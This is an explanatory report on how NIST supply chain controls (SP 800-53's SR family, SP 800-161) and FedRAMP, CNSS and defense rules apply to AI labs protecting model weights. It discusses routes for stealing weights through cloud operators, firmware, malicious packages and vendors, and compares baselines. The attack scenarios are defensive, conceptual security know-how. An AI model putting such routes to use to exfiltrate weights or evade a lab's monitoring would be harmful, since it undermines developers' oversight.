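# NIST supply chain risk management controls applied to AI developers

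## What does an AI lab depend on, and what counts as supply chain risk?

Cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM) means finding and reducing the security risks that enter an organization through the software, hardware, cloud services and contractors it gets from others. In the United States, the reference guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not enforce its guidance, which becomes binding when another body, most often the federal government as a buyer, writes it into rules and contracts.

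Two of those documents matter most for suppliers. Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls, which are numbered requirements such as keeping audit logs or limiting who can log in. An organization picks the controls that suit each of its systems. NIST's fifth revision, published in September 2020, added a family of controls for supply chain risk under the letters SR. SP 800-161 is the companion guide to running a program around such controls. Its current edition, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), provides templates for policies, plans and risk assessments. It also explains what each of the catalog's other control families, from access control to personnel security, means when suppliers are involved. NIST last updated the guide in November 2024.

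NIST wrote both documents under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes it responsible for setting minimum security requirements for federal information systems. The requirements don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree. Private organizations may use the guidance voluntarily, so a company that trains AI models has no duty to follow it by default.

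An AI lab most needs to protect its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model elsewhere indefinitely, without the lab's monitoring or refusals. The code that handles the weights needs nearly as much protection, as do the credentials that give access to them, because a thief usually has to exploit one or the other.

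### The vocabulary, in one small project

Suppose a researcher wants a program that sorts customer emails into complaints and questions. She rents a machine with one graphics chip from a cloud company, downloads a small open language model and a public collection of labelled emails, and writes sixty lines of Python to adapt the model to the task. Her script uses three software packages: PyTorch for the arithmetic, Transformers to load the model and Datasets to read the emails.

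The cloud company is a *supplier*, an organization that provides goods or services under an agreement. A *component* is any part that goes into the finished system, so the model file, the emails and the packages are all components. A *dependency* is software that other software needs in order to run. PyTorch, Transformers and Datasets are dependencies of the script, and they have dependencies of their own. Datasets needs pandas, a package for working with tables. Pandas needs python-dateutil, which reads dates, and python-dateutil needs six, a single file of code that once helped programmers support both Python 2 and Python 3. A *transitive dependency*, such as six in this script, is software that a project needs only because another dependency needs it.

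The researcher's installer fetched six, a package she never asked for by name, from PyPI. PyPI is Python's *package registry*, a public service from which anyone can install software packages (JavaScript's is npm). When her script runs, the code in six has the same rights as her own sixty lines, so if the script can read the model file and open a network connection, six can too.

*Provenance* is the record of where a component came from, who has held it and how it has changed. For the Python package six, a full record would identify the source code the file was built from, the machine that packaged it and the account that uploaded it to PyPI. For the language model, it would also cover the training data, which few model makers publish in full.

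The definitions leave a gap. The researcher depends on the people who maintain the Python package six, but they don't count as her suppliers because they have no agreement with her.

### What a frontier lab takes from others

A frontier lab, a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability, does what the researcher did with far more money and many more outside parties. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and searched public documents for their business relationships. From more than 13,000 documents, they extracted a network of about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appear only rarely. They call one organization "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip makers and data annotators are far upstream in this network, and cloud companies are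 between the chip makers and the labs.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure. This division works well for asking whether an AI system's outputs are fit for their purpose, but less well for theft. An office chat service, for example, contributes nothing to a model, but an intruder who reads the chat may still learn how to reach the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, is a better guide to theft. It sorts the ways of stealing weights into nine categories, one of which is supply chain attacks, and splits those attacks by what the attacker compromises: services and equipment the lab uses, code the lab brings into its own codebase, or vendors with access to the lab's information.

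Computing capacity is the largest item among services and equipment by cost, and probably by exposure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX. A model's weights must be on these operators' machines whenever it trains or answers users there, so an attacker who takes over an operator's administrative systems may be able to reach the storage or memory that holds them. RAND cites two earlier cloud security failures of this kind: ChaosDB, a weakness in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed the remote takeover of customers' accounts, and the Storm-0558 attack, in which intruders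 used a stolen cryptographic key to forge login tokens for the Outlook accounts of dozens of organizations.

An AI lab with its own data centers still depends on whoever operates them. Anthropic is now setting up what it calls Anthropic Direct, sites that are its own in a loose sense: partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. The prospectus also acknowledges that the big cloud suppliers compete with Anthropic and could learn how its business runs from its usage. The privileged access that creates this commercial risk also makes an operator an attractive target for spies.

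AI labs also depend on the suppliers of the chips and servers inside these buildings. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and these designers rely on manufacturers such as TSMC. Every server also carries firmware, low-level code that starts before the operating system. Malicious firmware could read model weights from memory after the lab's own software has decrypted them. RAND points to firmware vulnerabilities in equipment from the hardware maker Gigabyte that put millions of servers at risk. It also lists alleged Chinese tampering with server hardware, but the evidence for deliberate hardware implants is much weaker than the evidence for bad firmware.

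A lab also depends on ordinary business services such as chat, video calls, documentation, code hosting and the identity provider that staff use to log in. These services can put model weights at risk even if they don't store them, because an intruder who controls the identity provider can log in as an engineer whose account can read the weights. In 2022, a breach of the identity provider Okta put 366 client companies within reach of the hacking group Lapsus$, by RAND's count. The group got in through one of Okta's own vendors, which most of those clients had presumably never assessed. These services also hold much of a lab's knowledge. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them harder to lock in one place than weights.

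A lab brings many outside packages into its codebase, and any of them could be malicious. A malicious package that a training job loads can read whatever the job can read, including model weights. In a 2018 case that RAND cites, somebody slipped code for stealing Bitcoin wallets into a dependency of event-stream, a popular npm package. Nearly two months passed before anyone noticed, and by then the code had been downloaded 8 million times. RAND puts deliberate compromise of machine learning software in a separate category of AI-specific attacks. In 2024, the experts it interviewed mostly agreed that they could not say how feasible those attacks were. The package compromises of 2026 have removed some of that doubt.

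Models and datasets from outside a lab are also part of its supply chain, although people tend to think of them as data. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted more than two million models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and such sites increasingly resemble package registries. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that a model repository can include code that runs when someone loads the model, and that an adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behavior without changing the base weights. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes malicious models from 2023 and early 2024 that could copy out data or install backdoors on downloaders' machines. Loading a stranger's model inside a lab's research cluster can therefore give that stranger a foothold next to the lab's own weights. A poisoned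 dataset can spoil a model's behavior but seldom helps anyone steal the model, so RAND leaves it out of its list of theft routes. The exception is a dataset that comes with its own loading script, because that script is a program and can carry the same risks as other code.

The last of RAND's groups is vendors with access to information, and data-labelling firms are the obvious example for AI labs. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit people to write, grade and correct the examples that models learn from. If their staff have accounts on a lab's tools, an attacker who breaches the firm gets working logins and can move toward the weights if the lab's internal boundaries are weak. Nolan (2026) reported in April that Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The attack came through LiteLLM, an open-source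 package, so the incident involved two of RAND's groups.

In a second case from the same month, a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). One of them worked for a third-party contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group used the model but, on the public evidence, did not copy its weights, and the lab's internal security accounts for that difference.

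A supplier can belong to more than one of RAND's groups. Cloud operators and code hosts like GitHub, for example, provide a service and also have access to information. Keeping the groups separate is useful because each calls for different defenses.

Even a lab's largest dependencies are hard to identify from outside. *Adding it Up*, by the company-filings commentator Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners told the US securities regulator during 2026. It counts eighteen relationships, and both sides named each other in only four. The prospectus does not mention the network company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Securities disclosures are about finances, so these omissions don't show whether anyone's security is good or bad. But if a contract of that size can go unnamed, public documents are unlikely to reveal a lab's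 labelling subcontractors. The lab has to identify its dependencies itself, and the Okta breach suggests it also has to ask its suppliers for theirs.

### What counts as a risk

RAND describes a supply chain attack as intentional, while NIST also counts unintentional risks. Boyens and colleagues include products and services that may contain malicious functions, be counterfeit, or be vulnerable because they were carelessly made. Their example scenarios are foreign government control over a supplier, counterfeit telecommunications equipment, industrial espionage, inserted malicious code, unintentional compromise and the reuse of vulnerable components. NIST also considers resilience and quality, so a cloud company that kept scarce chips for itself would count as a supply chain risk even if no secrets had leaked.

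A flaw in a supplier's software can expose a lab's weights whether or not someone planted it. RAND's examples of supply chain attacks include Log4Shell, an accidental flaw that remained in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component, for close to a decade before criminals exploited it. None of the supply chain incidents RAND lists ended with the theft of a frontier model's weights, and its experts disagreed far more about the feasibility of supply chain attacks than about that of ordinary hacking. The incidents show that such attacks can succeed against capable organizations, but how often an attacker could use one to reach a lab's weights remains a matter of judgment.

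The SolarWinds attack did the most to change official thinking. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, so customers give it wide access to their systems. By September 2019 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company's network. That autumn they practiced inserting harmless test code into Orion during the build, and in February 2020 they added a backdoor the same way. SolarWinds then signed the update with its genuine key and sent it out through the normal channel. Around 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers exploited only a small fraction of them, but RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, all suppliers to AI labs, among the companies affected, and the Pentagon and the US government's own cybersecurity agency among the public bodies.

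Before the SolarWinds attack, the standard advice was to install updates promptly and check that the signature was the vendor's. Customers who followed it got the backdoor with a valid signature, because a signature shows who released a file but not what happened to it before release. The attack gave buyers reason to ask how a vendor guards the machines that build its software, and gave engineers reason to produce evidence about each build that outsiders could check. In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that pushed federal agencies toward both practices, and the 2022 edition of SP 800-161 has an appendix responding to it.

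A lab can't manage supply chain risk by refusing updates. Log4Shell had a patch soon after it became public, but 11 percent of Java codebases were still vulnerable to it when RAND published its report in 2024. Installing every update immediately exposes a lab to any compromise of its vendors' build systems, while waiting leaves it running software with flaws that attackers already know how to exploit.

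## What do the NIST supply chain controls say?

The supply chain family in NIST's catalog has twelve controls, SR-1 to SR-12, and fifteen control enhancements, which are optional additions that strengthen a control. SR-3(3), for example, is the third enhancement to SR-3. Much of the text is older than the family. Before the fifth revision, the catalog's acquisitions family had a single control for supply chain protection, with fifteen enhancements, and also had controls on tampering and counterfeit parts. SP 800-53B, a companion to the catalog, lists where each of them went. Supplier reviews became SR-6, agreements between organizations became SR-8, and component authenticity became SR-11. Eight of the family's 27 controls and enhancements come from the tampering and counterfeit controls. These eight fit a delivery of servers much better than a download of Python packages, although SR-11(1)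 mentions counterfeit software as well as hardware.

NIST doesn't expect anyone to adopt all 27. For each system, a federal agency separately rates the worst harm that a leak, corrupted data and an outage could do as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. The agency then starts from a *baseline*, the set of controls that NIST has selected for that rating, and adjusts it to its own circumstances. By this reasoning, a cluster that stores frontier model weights would rate high because of the harm a leak could do, even if an outage would do little.

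FedRAMP and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) also select controls. FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, has four certification classes. Classes B, C and D grew out of the low, moderate and high baselines. CNSS sets rules for the military, intelligence and similar systems that NIST's standards don't automatically cover. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) contains separate low, moderate and high selections for those systems.

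### The twelve controls and their enhancements

The last two columns of each table give the lowest baseline or class that includes an entry. For example, "Low / B" means the entry is in every NIST baseline and in FedRAMP's Classes B, C and D.

| Group | Control | What the organization must do | NIST / FedRAMP | CNSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program duties | SR-1 Policy and procedures | Write a supply chain risk policy with procedures, put an official in charge of it and keep it up to date | Low / B | Low |
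| | SR-2 Risk management plan | Plan for the risks to named systems from research through to disposal, and keep the plan confidential | Low / B | Low |
| | SR-3 Controls and processes | Run a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, and apply a list of protective measures | Low / B | Low |
| Buying and agreements | SR-5 Acquisition strategies | Use buying methods and contract terms that reduce supply chain risk | Low / B | Low |
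| | SR-6 Supplier assessments | Review the risks of suppliers and their products at set intervals | Moderate / C | Low |
| | SR-8 Notification agreements | Agree with others in the supply chain on notice of compromises | Low / B | Low |
| Provenance | SR-4 Provenance | Keep a valid record of the origin and history of named systems, components and data | None | Low |
| Secrecy | SR-7 Operations security | Protect information about the supply chain | None | High |
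| Physical integrity | SR-9 Tamper resistance | Run a program against tampering | High / D | High |
| | SR-10 Inspection | Inspect named systems or components for tampering | Low / B | Low |
| | SR-11 Authenticity | Keep counterfeit components out and report any that turn up | Low / B | Low |
| | SR-12 Disposal | Dispose of named components, data and tools by set methods | Low / B | Low |

| Enhancement | What it adds | NIST / FedRAMP | CNSS |
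|---|---|---|---|
| SR-2(1) | A team for supply chain risk | Low / B | Low |
| SR-3(1) | Several different sources for named components | None | High |
| SR-3(2) | Measures that limit harm from adversaries who target the supply chain | None | High |
| SR-3(3) | The main contractor's controls in subcontracts too | None | Low |
| SR-4(1) | Unique identities for the people, processes and elements in the supply chain | None | None |
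| SR-4(2) | Tracking of critical components through the supply chain | None | None |
| SR-4(3) | Checks that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered | None | None |
| SR-4(4) | Analysis of what critical products consist of and where the parts came from | None | None |
| SR-5(1) | An adequate supply of critical components | None | High |
| SR-5(2) | An assessment before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating anything | None | Moderate |
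| SR-6(1) | Testing or analysis of named parts of the supply chain | None | High |
| SR-9(1) | Anti-tamper technology throughout a system's development and life | High / D | High |
| SR-11(1) | Staff training in spotting counterfeits | Low / B | Low |
| SR-11(2) | Control over components that are away for repair | Low / B | Low |
| SR-11(3) | Regular scans for counterfeits | None | None |

An organization can satisfy SR-1 with documents alone. SR-2 is more demanding because it requires a plan that covers the research, purchase, operation and disposal of whichever systems the plan names. The organization must also protect the plan, because an attacker could use it to find weak suppliers.

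SR-5, SR-6 and SR-8 depend on having someone to buy from or make an agreement with, so they don't cover the volunteers who maintain free Python packages.

SR-4 covers data as well as components, so a lab could apply it to training datasets and downloaded model files in addition to servers and software. The organization decides which systems, components and data to include.

SR-7 is an awkward fit for a company that sells shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus names the cloud companies that supply its computing capacity, and a foreign intelligence service can read it as easily as an investor can. A listed lab could still apply SR-7 to finer details, such as which data center holds which model's weights or which contractor services the machines there.

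NIST has revised the catalog since 2020 without changing this list. An executive order in June 2025 directed NIST to add guidance on deploying patches and updates securely, and release 5.2.0 in August put the new material in other families. SI-2(7) covers finding out why a software update went wrong and correcting the cause, SA-15(13) covers a common format for security logs, and SA-24 covers designing systems that keep working during an attack. All three help more with an update that breaks something than with one that an attacker has poisoned. The only SR entry directly about updates is SR-5(2), the assessment before a change, and no NIST baseline includes it.

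### Which entries the baselines leave out

NIST selects 11 of the 27 entries for low-impact systems, 12 for moderate and 14 for high. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* marks the same sets for Classes B, C and D. NIST's high baseline and FedRAMP's Class D therefore both leave out provenance (SR-4), secrecy about the supply chain (SR-7) and the passing of requirements to subcontractors (SR-3(3)). FedRAMP does add a requirement to SR-3 that cloud companies document the chain of custody of their devices, including replacements, before the devices enter the certified system. This creates a provenance record for hardware, but there is no similar requirement for software packages.

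The classes do not match the old ratings exactly. FedRAMP's guide to marketplace listings gives Low, Moderate and High as the historical names of Classes B, C and D. However, FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* describes the match with NIST's baselines as loose, because companies adjust the controls and because an agency may use a lower-class service inside a higher-rated system if it compensates for the difference. A class shows how much evidence a company has agreed to supply about its service, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat it as a measure of security. A company can get Class A, the entry level, with a recent outside audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how a firm's security controls worked over a period of months. The Class A rules that FedRAMP (2026) adopted in June do not name any SR controls.

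These lists also belong to a FedRAMP certification route, built from SP 800-53, that will take no new applications after June 11, 2027. Its replacement, 20x, relies on what FedRAMP calls key security indicators, many of which companies must verify by automated means. FedRAMP (2026) plans to pilot Class D on the new route in late 2026 and open it in early 2027.

For national security systems, CNSS selects 14 SR entries at low, 15 at moderate and 22 at high. At high, it adds eight to NIST's baseline: SR-3(1), SR-3(2), SR-3(3), SR-4, SR-5(1), SR-5(2), SR-6(1) and SR-7. SR-4 and SR-3(3) apply at all three levels, so even the least sensitive national security system has to keep provenance records and pass requirements down to subcontractors, which the most demanding class of commercial cloud service does not have to do.

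CNSS attributes the difference to its assumptions that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers with the resources to keep trying for months or years, are targeting the systems and may already be inside. It gives these attackers as a reason for adding SR-4 and SR-3(3). A frontier lab's situation is closer to the one CNSS assumes than to an ordinary federal office's, since the people most likely to want its weights include foreign intelligence services. On that reasoning, a lab that picked the high baseline from SP 800-53B because it sounds strictest would be starting from the wrong list.

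Even CNSS doesn't select any of the four enhancements to SR-4. One of them, SR-4(3), checks that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered, and is the closest the SR family comes to a technical test of provenance. Controls elsewhere in the catalog cover some of that work. NIST's high baseline includes SI-7(15), which requires an organization to verify software cryptographically before installing it. FedRAMP's Class B also includes RA-3(1), a supply chain risk assessment, and Class C adds IR-6(3), which covers sharing incident information along the supply chain. Counting only SR controls therefore understates how much of a baseline concerns suppliers.

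The Defense Department builds on both lists in its rules for cloud services, which it sorts by impact level. Level 5 covers unclassified national security systems and other sensitive but unclassified information that needs extra protection, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, starts from FedRAMP's high baseline for both levels. It also requires CNSS's additional controls at Level 6 and for national security systems at Level 5. *Supply Chain Risk Management*, part of myctrl.tools' online index of security frameworks, shows the same 22 SR entries at both levels, including SR-4, and does not separate national security systems from the rest of Level 5. DISA's wording leaves it less clear that SR-4 applies to a Level 5 service that handles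 only the other sensitive information.

### Filling in the blanks

Most SR controls contain blanks, which NIST calls *organization-defined parameters*. The organization fills some with a frequency or a job title, and others with the substance of the requirement. SR-3(b) is the clearest example. It requires the organization to use certain controls to protect a system against supply chain risks and "to limit the harm or consequences from supply chain-related events", and it ends with a blank where the organization specifies those controls.

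Suppose a lab runs a training cluster in a leased data center. Its training jobs install Python packages from PyPI, and the weights sit in storage that the jobs can read. One way for the lab to complete SR-3(b) is this:

Each new supplier completes a security questionnaire before signing a contract, purchasing staff have antivirus software on their laptops, and the cluster's configuration files are backed up weekly.

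Another is this:

Training jobs install packages only from the lab's internal copy of the registry. The copy accepts a new version after it has been public for 14 days and rejects any file that does not match its recorded hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Training jobs cannot open connections to the internet. Only a job's own credential can read the weights, and it expires when the job ends. Two lab employees must approve any supplier account that can reach the weight storage. Technicians verify the firmware of every replacement server before connecting it to the cluster.

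Now an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a version of a popular package that looks for very large files and uploads them. At the first lab, the package runs inside a training job, reads the weights and sends them out. The lab never sent the maintainer a questionnaire, the laptops in purchasing are not involved, and the backups work but don't prevent the theft.

The second lab has more than one chance to stop the attack. The 14-day wait, known as a release cooldown, keeps the package out if someone discovers the malicious code within that time. That often isn't enough, as the code in event-stream went unnoticed for nearly two months. If the package does get in, it can read the weights but has no direct way to send them anywhere. It could still spoil the training run, and an attacker who had already broken into another of the lab's systems might find an indirect way to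 get the weights out.

Both labs satisfy SR-3(b). Each has a list with at least one measure that protects the cluster and one that limits harm, and an assessor can confirm that each lab does what its list describes. SR-3 also requires the lab to record the list in a security plan or a supply chain plan, and both have. An experienced assessor might call the first list inadequate, and a government customer might refuse it, but they would be relying on their own judgment of the risk, because little in the wording of SR-3(b) supports them.

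The strength of such a control therefore depends on who fills in its blanks. NIST's process allows a law, regulation or policy to prescribe the values. CNSS prescribes some of them, requiring an organization to review its supply chain policy and plan at least annually, and to assess its suppliers at least annually or when events call for it. It prescribes no values for the measures in SR-3(b) or for SR-4, so the operator of a national security system chooses which components need provenance records, and could list the servers but leave out every software package.

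A prescribed value can also exclude the hardest cases. CNSS's value for SI-7(15), which requires organizations to verify software before installation, covers only software and firmware from vendors or sources that provide the cryptographic means of checking it. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to anything published without a signature or similar evidence.

FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks for the companies it certified. In June 2026 it decided that companies will instead enter what they actually do, and FedRAMP and the agencies will review it. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that the old values came from defense and homeland security standards that predate those departments' use of commercial clouds, and that they pushed companies into building special government versions of their products. It adds that companies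 treated the minimum as their target. If the value was 30 days, they made 30 days their goal in the paperwork, even where their commercial service did the same job daily.

The second argument is plausible for frequencies. FedRAMP bases it on its own observation of company documents and gives no figures. But a company whose practice falls short of the old minimum may now write down the weaker value, and a reviewer has to notice and object. A prescribed list for SR-3(b) might also lead companies to do no more than it requires, but it would at least rule out the questionnaire and the backups.

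### What SP 800-161 adds

SP 800-161 also leaves the blanks unfilled, but it provides a way to decide who should fill them in. Boyens and colleagues divide an organization into three levels and mark each control with the levels that should carry it out. Level 1 is the enterprise, where executives set strategy and policy. Level 2 is the mission or business process, which in a company usually means a division or a major program. Level 3 is operational and covers individual systems and the people who build and run them.

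In a lab, the top executives might decide at Level 1 that no outside company may hold a readable copy of the weights, except cloud operators they have approved. At Level 2, the head of training would turn that rule into terms for every supplier of computing capacity. At Level 3, the team that runs a particular cluster would write the plan for it. NIST's template for such a plan covers network diagrams, an inventory, connections to other systems, the details of each control, the people responsible and arrangements for emergencies. A separate template for risk assessments covers threats, weaknesses, likely impact and possible responses.

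The strict SR-3(b) list above belongs in a Level 3 plan, but the cluster team could not enforce all of it alone. If a cloud company insists that its support staff need standing access to the storage and two engineers withhold approval, whoever negotiated the contract will soon object. The engineers need executives at Level 1 to have decided beforehand that security staff may reject a supplier. This seems to be the best argument for having three levels. Boyens and colleagues also describe a central program office that coordinates the work across the levels.

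SP 800-161 has almost a hundred pages of guidance on the controls. About seven cover the SR family, while eleven cover configuration management, the family on inventories and changes to systems. NIST evidently doesn't regard supply chain security as a matter for the SR family alone.

The guidance covers 17 of the catalog's 27 entries in the SR family and adds one of its own, SR-13, an inventory of suppliers. According to myctrl.tools, the 17 include SR-4, SR-7 and SR-3(3), none of which is in any SP 800-53B baseline. The guidance has no entries for the SR-4 enhancements, but it does cover software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. The November 2024 update clarified the advice on these lists and on vulnerability reports. NIST described the other changes in the update as corrections, for example to the numbering of enhancements.

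SP 800-161 also has a C-SCRM baseline, which is a single list for every organization, whereas SP 800-53B has three baselines that grow with the impact of a system. NIST started with the supplier-related controls in its low-impact baseline, across all families, and added some others. A lab with a high-impact training cluster would therefore want to use the C-SCRM baseline in addition to the high baseline, because NIST chose the low-impact controls for systems where a breach does limited harm.

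The same summary of controls marks the ones that should *flow down*, meaning that a main contractor should write them into its agreements with subcontractors. SR-3(3) is less selective and requires every control in the main contract to appear in the subcontracts. For a lab, the main contractor could be the company that operates its data center, and the subcontractors could be the firms that install and repair the machines. The Okta breach shows why covering subcontractors matters, because only Okta could have imposed requirements on the vendor through which the intruders came in.

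## Who can require an AI lab to follow them?

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so a lab normally has to follow SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 only if it sells to the government, and usually only for the product or service it sells.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run on its behalf. A binding federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their controls from SP 800-53. If the Department of Energy hired a lab to run a chatbot for its staff, the department would have to make sure that the chatbot's servers met the controls, and it would write the necessary terms into the contract. FISMA would not give the department authority over the lab's other servers.

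When a federal agency buys from an AI lab, SP 800-161 treats the lab as the supplier. Boyens and colleagues wrote it for agencies that need to know whether their suppliers are safe to depend on. An agency that followed the guidance might ask the lab how it vets its own suppliers, and could refuse to buy if the answers were poor.

A lab that sells to the military or the intelligence agencies is still subject to these controls despite the exemption for national security systems, because the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) requires those systems to follow its own, longer selection from the same catalog.

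### What one FedRAMP authorization covers

Federal agencies normally get commercial cloud services through FedRAMP. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization, through the new 20x route, for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions for government customers, with more access restrictions and fewer features than the standard products. Government customers must send their API requests to a dedicated address, and ChatGPT on the web offers them only its basic chat mode. Models for images, speech and the life sciences are not available to them yet. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* lists the same two offerings as the company's government products.

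The *authorization boundary* is the part of an organization's systems that an assessment covers. OpenAI's boundary includes the government versions of its products and whatever supports them. None of the three documents mentions the clusters where OpenAI trains its models.

FedRAMP requires a company on its 20x route to include in its assessment anything likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. OpenAI promises not to train on an agency's prompts and files, so they go to the machines that run the finished model but not to the training cluster. The weights are OpenAI's property, so stealing them is not in itself a breach of federal data.

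The boundary should arguably be wider. An attacker who tampered with a training run could plant a flaw in a model that later processes an agency's files, so the training cluster could affect the integrity of federal data. FedRAMP could read its rule to include the cluster, but nothing in OpenAI's published descriptions suggests that it did.

The narrow boundary seriously limits protection against theft of model weights. OpenAI offers government customers all the flagship GPT models in its commercial API, so it presumably keeps copies of the same weights in the government service, the commercial service and its research systems. If a malicious Python package in a research job copied the weights out, the thief would have the model even though the government service was untouched and its authorization still valid.

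The authorization also doesn't show how OpenAI applies the SR controls inside the boundary, because a company on the 20x route provides evidence that it meets key security indicators instead of addressing each control individually.

FedRAMP set up a priority process for AI services and put ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list, partly because of its business features and its guarantee of data separation. These are sensible criteria for a buyer, but they protect the customer's information, and the model weights matter only as part of the service.

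A FedRAMP authorization may still affect the rest of a lab somewhat. A company that sets up a supply chain team and learns to review vendors for one product may well use the same people and forms elsewhere. But a separate government version of the product makes it easy to limit the stricter practices to that version.

### Defense contracts

Anthropic's case is similar, although its government approvals go further. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, and the Defense Department cleared Claude in June 2025 for FedRAMP High work and for impact levels 4 and 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, meaning unclassified information that law or policy restricts.

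The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The requirements of level 5, which include the provenance control SR-4 in myctrl.tools' listing, therefore fall mainly on the environment that hosts Claude, not on the separate clusters where Anthropic trained it.

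Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. These tests show how the delivered model behaves on those prompts, but they can't show whether an intruder's package ran inside the training job or whether a foreign intelligence service already has a copy of the weights.

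Anthropic also has a Top Secret facility clearance, which a Defense Department agency granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance process closely examines a company, including its ownership and management. But the clearance requires the company to protect the government's classified information, which does not include the weights of a commercial model.

Other contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of NIST requirements drawn from the moderate baseline. The Defense Department checks their compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Many of these contractors need an outside assessor, which makes CMMC stricter than a rule that relies on self-assessment.

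But CMMC has few requirements about suppliers. Level 2, the usual level for this kind of information, still uses the 110 requirements in the second revision of SP 800-171, which has no supply chain family. NIST added one in the third revision in 2024, with requirements for a supply chain plan, buying methods that reduce risk, and a process to find and fix weaknesses. Level 3, which is for the most sensitive programs, adds duties to assess supply chain risks and plan for them.

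CMMC also has a narrow boundary, covering the systems that handle the government's information and the systems that protect them. A lab with one defense contract could put that information on a few dozen isolated machines and get only those certified, leaving out its training clusters.

Congress has given the department a way to reach further. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, tells the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework has to address supply chain threats, insider threats, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. It can draw on NIST's publications and build on CMMC. Most importantly for a lab, the act counts a system's source code and model weights among the components to protect, along with the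 methods and data used to develop it. (Section 1512 deals with the department's own AI security policy.)

Of the routes described so far, only Section 1513 is aimed at protecting model weights from theft. It does not bind a lab until the department writes the framework and puts it into its acquisition rules and contracts. The act required the department to report its progress to Congress by June 16, 2026. The department could also write the framework narrowly, for instance by covering only the copies of the weights that it receives. A lab that finds the terms too costly can stop selling to the military, which a company earning most of its money elsewhere could afford to do.

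### The attestation rule that OMB withdrew

Until January 2026, there was another route, which covered how a company makes its software. In 2022, after the SolarWinds attack, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told agencies to use software only from producers that signed a standard form. OMB amended this rule in 2023.

A producer that signed the form attested that it built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, maintained provenance for its own code and third-party components to the greatest extent feasible, and checked for vulnerabilities. These practices came from NIST's guidance on secure software development, SP 800-218.

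This rule came closer than FedRAMP to covering the places where a lab writes and builds code. If an agency used ChatGPT, the rule covered how OpenAI developed the product, wherever it did so. But companies attested to their own compliance, the phrase "to the greatest extent feasible" left them a lot of room, and it was unclear whether training a model counted as developing software. Still, someone senior had to sign, and a false signature carried legal risk.

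OMB withdrew both memorandums on January 23, 2026, through a new one, M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from its software and hardware suppliers. An agency may still ask for the form, a software bill of materials, or both, but no government-wide rule requires it to. A lab could therefore face different questions from different agencies, and an agency without enough staff might ask none.

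### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

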